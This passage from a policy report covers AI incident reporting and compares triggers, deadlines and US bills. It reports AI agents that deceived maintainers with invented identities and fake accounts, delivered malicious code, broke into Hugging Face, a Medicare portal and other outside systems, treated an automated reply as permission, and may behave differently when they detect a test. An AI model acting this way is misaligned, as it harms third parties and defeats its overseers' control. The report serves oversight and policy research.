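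| UK network security rules | Very probably not; they cover essential services and some digital providers |
| Computer Misuse Act | Officials can commit offences under it, but the main ones require knowledge or intent |
| US practices on control incidents | No; they are voluntary, though written for evaluators as well as developers |
| GitHub's terms of service | Yes, as a contract |

GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, so the clearest violation was a breach of contract with a private company. UK government departments also have internal security standards that cover incidents, but a maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive cannot enforce them.

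California law probably didn't require Anthropic and OpenAI to report the incident either, because the agents deceived software maintainers and not their own developers. The case for a duty to report under the EU AI Act is also weak, because the attacks failed and caused no known harm.

UK AISI nevertheless disclosed the incident within a week of finding it, which was better than OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare portal. An institute risks less by disclosing than a company does, because it has no customers or investors to lose. But UK AISI decided for itself what to publish and when, and a less scrupulous tester could have removed the fake accounts and told nobody outside GitHub.

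UK AISI was one of two testers that disclosed such incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A reporting rule that covers only developers would miss incidents that begin with an evaluator, unless the evaluator tells the developer and the developer is then required to report them.

### Turning an incident into a test

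In September UK AISI tested whether newer models would attempt similar attacks, this time in a simulation with no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, before its public release and with its classifiers off, invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. These actions all closely resemble what happened in July.

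GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain them.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no, but a company that lets agents work overnight may well have set up a similar automatic reply.

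According to UK AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It might attack more freely when it appears that nobody can get hurt, or behave better when the situation looks like a test. The institute concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt this outside a simulation, and adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such behaviour.

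OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that the model is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both sets of results could be right, because a hard hacking exercise gives a model a reason to attack and most coding tasks don't. The 29.2 per cent figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as how often a model tries to attack. Sol may have tried to attack less often, or more of its attempts may have failed. A developer deciding where to deploy the model would want to know which, because a more skilled model with the same tendency to attack is more dangerous.

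UK AISI considers information from past incidents a valuable tool for assessing models. It therefore has reason to want detailed incident reports, since a timeline and a transcript can be turned into a test for the next model. The institute acknowledges that this method finds only repeats of known failures, and that spotting new ones remains "an urgent and open technical question".

### The institutes' part in the 2026 investigations

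No AI safety institute has published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach or of the intrusions by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models. METR did the main outside work on the Hugging Face breach, with access that OpenAI agreed to give. The Associated Press says CAISI kept a low profile as developers disclosed their incidents. In Australia, the prime minister's department, not the safety institute, led the review of the Medicare breach.

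UK AISI has investigated more than any other institute, and it was investigating its own test. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project. Anthropic, the model's developer, also planned to assess the transcripts.

If a developer has kept the original model, instructions and test environment and is willing to share them, AI safety institutes could rerun an incident many times to see how often the behaviour returns. With the same material, they could change one condition, such as internet access or the wording of the task, to learn what makes the behaviour more likely. They could also check whether the developer's repair worked and whether rival models behave in the same way.

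Even a perfect rerun of an incident would show only what could have caused it. In late November 2026, a cyberattack disabled many of the UK's online benefits services for days. Engadget calls it an AI-powered hack, but according to TRT Haber the government had not said who was behind it. The Zero Energy results, published the same week, showed that two current models could break into a fairly well-protected network, but they cannot show that a model carried out this attack. To establish that, investigators would need the affected department's logs and, if an agent was involved, the records of the company or person running it.

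## How reporting rules could be redesigned

A government may want incident reports to help a whole industry learn from a failure, or to hold one company to account. These aims conflict, because a company that expects a fine will reveal as little as it can, but an agency that promises never to punish anyone can do little about a reckless company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine US industries and finds that systems serving both aims are rare.

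### What other industries do

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cyber security, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compare them on seven points: the aim, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They look at harm that AI causes, not attacks on AI systems, so their findings apply to an agent's escape but not to the theft of a model's weights.

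Compulsory reporting generally covers serious harm and goes to a regulator. There is some evidence that it works. One study found that when states required companies to report cyber incidents to the Attorney General, identity theft complaints fell by about 10 per cent on average.

Near misses are far more common than incidents that cause serious harm, and people usually report them through voluntary systems. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A reporting rule limited to serious harm would miss most of the incidents worth learning from.

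The best-known voluntary reporting system is in aviation. The US aviation regulator handed it to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

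Wei and Heim doubt that AI is similar enough to aviation for the same reporting model to work. AI developers are reluctant to share technical information with competitors, and the harm their products cause is spread across many industries. Wei and Heim do not recommend one design or calculate whether reporting is worth its cost. They suggest that mandatory reporting in stages may suit severe AI incidents, with voluntary channels for the rest.

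### The bills before Congress

At least three federal bills introduced in 2026 would require incident reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act was introduced in June, before the Hugging Face breach, but it would require reports of the widest range of incidents.

| Bill | Sponsors | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and four others | Unauthorised access to model weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Commerce Department | Introduced 23 July; referred to two House committees |
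| S. 5601 | Jim Banks (R), Kirsten Gillibrand (D) | Acute national security risk involving a large Pentagon AI supplier | 72 hours | Defense Department | Introduced 29 September; referred to Senate Armed Services |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran (R) | Evasion of oversight, unauthorised access, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Department | Introduced in June; referred to committee |

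LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the act's sponsors and status, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the details of S. 5601.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, copies much of the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, but would make a theft of model weights or a loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately and carry a fine of up to $1 million, so failing to report for a month could in principle cost $30 million. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' June draft had allowed 15 days to report.

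*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach the House floor in December. No report of either had appeared by early December. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

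The AI Agent Accountability Act from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they knew, or had reason to know, of the agents' hacking abilities and failed to add reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A bipartisan group led by Chris Coons wants the FTC to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senate leaders were also discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that this measure was unlikely to become law because President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules.

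### The trigger

The state laws and the EU AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Under that test, a developer would report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of its own security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either.

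Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes close to this. It also defines a near miss unusually precisely, as a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and was avoided only because of luck or someone else's actions, not because of the developer's safeguards. In UK AISI's July test, for example, a volunteer maintainer stopped the malicious code. But the bill would require a report only when there was a serious risk to national security or public safety, and the model's developer, not the institute, would have to file it.

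A wide reporting trigger can produce more reports than officials can handle. Moran's bill covers any ability that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks, which most new frontier models probably have. Arnold and Llerena argue that a wide trigger is workable if each report is short, and that lawmakers can reserve longer disclosures for a narrower group of events. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the trigger, because some events will stop being informative once people understand them.

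Companies can also exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to unclear rules on safety defects by denying that problems were defects or related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for a problem it had denied was a safety defect. The term "loss of control" could invite similar arguments, whereas it is much easier to establish whether an agent entered someone else's computer.

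### Internal models, and the reward for not looking

Arnold and Llerena want the rules to focus less on a model's release. Developers usually have their most capable models before anyone else, and may test them with fewer safeguards. Both House bills cover unreleased models, and the FRONTIER Act also requires summaries of the risks of internal use every three months, unless the Commerce Department agrees to another schedule.

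Outsiders rarely see what happens inside a laboratory, so the reporting duty depends on what the developer chooses to find out. Suppose that two developers' agents have each broken into four companies. The developer that searches its logs and finds all four intrusions has to report them, while the one that never searches has to report nothing, keeps a cleaner-looking record and saves the cost of the search. A duty tied to risk assessments has the same flaw.

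Lawmakers can reduce this reward for ignorance in several ways. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. A law could also require developers to keep logs, search them at fixed intervals, and report even when they find nothing. The reporting deadline could count from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident, as US health-privacy rules already do for breaches.

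That last option would have mattered in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the intrusion. But it would cause disputes, because nobody has settled how quickly a careful developer should spot one bad run among millions. Requiring searches at fixed intervals is cruder but easier to enforce.

### The clock

Companies can report incidents soon after discovering them, at regular intervals, or both. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a brief report soon after discovery, with details to follow. Arnold and Llerena accept that approach but think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could be reported on a more relaxed timetable. They cite METR's argument that periodic reports remove the temptation to rush assessments just before a release.

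A government that wants to learn from incidents can wait for a report, but a victim whose server still has an open flaw, as in the Medicare case, needs to know sooner. A law could require an immediate warning to the organisation that the agent entered and a fuller report to the government later. The incident provisions in both House bills cover only reports to the Commerce Department and do not require the developer to warn the victim.

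### Contents and evidence

The FRONTIER Act would initially require a report nearly as short as California's, though the Commerce Department could add requirements by regulation. Under Moran's bill, companies would provide a detailed description of the incident, any known cause or failed safeguard, the implications for national security or public safety, and updates as they learn more.

Arnold and Llerena also want reports to cover how the model's safeguards differed from those on public versions, how hard the incident was to stop, whether any harm is continuing, and what will change before testing resumes. The last item would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests.

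No form can cover every important question, so they also want agencies to have investigative powers. Developers may object that detailed accounts expose trade secrets and working attacks. An agency could limit that risk by inspecting sensitive logs on the company's premises, much as METR did at OpenAI.

Demanding more evidence can also backfire. Wei and Heim warn that companies sometimes keep fewer records when they fear litigation. Reporting rules should therefore also require companies to preserve logs, starting before anyone knows that an incident has happened.

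### Who receives the report, and who else sees it

Reports can go to a regulator or, as in aviation, to a body with no regulatory power over the industry. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes have reason not to invite reports, because a long list of failures can make them look bad. The Commerce Department would be a regulator under the FRONTIER Act, because it would write rules and license the independent organisations that check the largest developers. An organisation that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

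One compromise is to send compulsory reports to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses to a body such as CAISSI. But every extra recipient adds paperwork, and in 2023 the US government already counted at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. A single intake point could avoid this. The Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and other emergencies and passes each one to the right agency.

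Arnold and Llerena want US states to share reports with the federal government, and the US to exchange selected information with its allies. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act already allows the EU to exchange information with countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements.

Wider sharing increases the chance of a leak, and a leaked report about an unpatched flaw could help attackers. In the nuclear industry, countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the international one, and they pass on only the lessons that others can use. For AI incidents, the maker of the vulnerable software might receive details of the flaw at once, while foreign governments receive an account of the agent's behaviour after the maker has fixed the flaw.

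### Protection for those who report

In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Moran's bill would give developers similar protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise that company, except for breaking the reporting law.

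A careless company might try to abuse this protection by reporting everything and then claiming that the facts can't be used against it. The bill partly addresses this by allowing cases based on information obtained independently. It also protects only documents made for the report, so the original logs should remain available to a court. Companies would probably still dispute whether an investigator who learned of an incident from the report had obtained the logs "independently".

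Anonymity works less well for developers than for pilots. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymised report described, and officials cannot easily follow up a report without knowing who sent it. Anonymity is more useful for employees, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues consider confidential whistleblower channels essential.

Outsiders can also help. They found the German wiki and raised the alarm about RubyGems. Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents but would not require officials to review the reports.

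### What developers have proposed

Developers have said they want clear rules, but they have said less about what those rules should contain. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a duty to report. Fischer and Presta point to growing self-governance, including OpenAI's apology to Australia and the reports both companies have published.

None of this amounts to a common disclosure standard, and the developers do not seem to have published a detailed proposal for one. Even a voluntary agreement could set a shared definition, a deadline for warning victims and a minimum list of facts. OpenAI's technical report is currently hard to compare with Anthropic's and almost impossible to compare with Meta's brief statement.

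### Three triggers applied to the cases of 2026

The table applies three possible triggers to the known incidents. "Serious harm" means death, serious injury, major disruption of critical infrastructure or major property damage. "Access" means an agent entered an outsider's system without permission. "Containment" means an agent passed a limit its developer meant to impose, even if a mistake left the limit unenforced. Each date assumes a report is due within 72 hours of when the developer first reasonably believes the trigger has been met.

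| Case | Serious harm | Access | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No | 23 July | 8 July, or late May if the first signs count |
| Anthropic, three organisations | No | 26–27 July | 26–27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | No | August | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | No | 15 August | Probably not; the agent seems to have been allowed online |
| Google, three companies | No | Probably early August | Probably early August |
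| Meta | No | Yes, date unknown | Probably, date unknown |
| OpenAI, German wiki | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | Probably not | Disputed | Unclear |
| UK AISI's test | No | No; the known attacks failed | No; the institute allowed internet access |
| Minor events added | Almost none | From a handful to about 100 | At least several dozen |

On the known facts, the harm trigger would have produced no reports. The access trigger would cover most of the serious cases, and would have brought news of the Medicare breach 26 days earlier. It would have made little difference at Hugging Face, because OpenAI publicly disclosed that incident on 21 July. Only the containment trigger could have produced a report before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but it probably would not cover the Medicare breach.

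None of the three would cover UK AISI's incident, even if the law applied to evaluators. Extending the access trigger to serious attempts against real outsiders would fix that, and would probably settle the RubyGems case if the researchers' account is right.

The estimates of minor events are rough. They draw on Parnes's count of disclosed cases, the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI says it has informed, and the 80 or more losses of control it reported to California. One incident can affect several organisations, and some incidents may not have involved a break-in. Incidents at other developers would add to OpenAI's figures, and a law that made companies search harder for incidents would raise the total further.

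Even several hundred reports a year should be manageable. NASA's aviation system has averaged roughly 40,000.

A combined rule could require a short notice within 72 hours whenever an agent enters or seriously attacks a third party's system, or reaches the open internet against its developer's intentions. Breaches that stay inside the developer's own network could go into a quarterly report. Under that rule, OpenAI might have owed its first notice in late May. Officials would then have had about six weeks to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face, though they might not have recognised the notice's importance.
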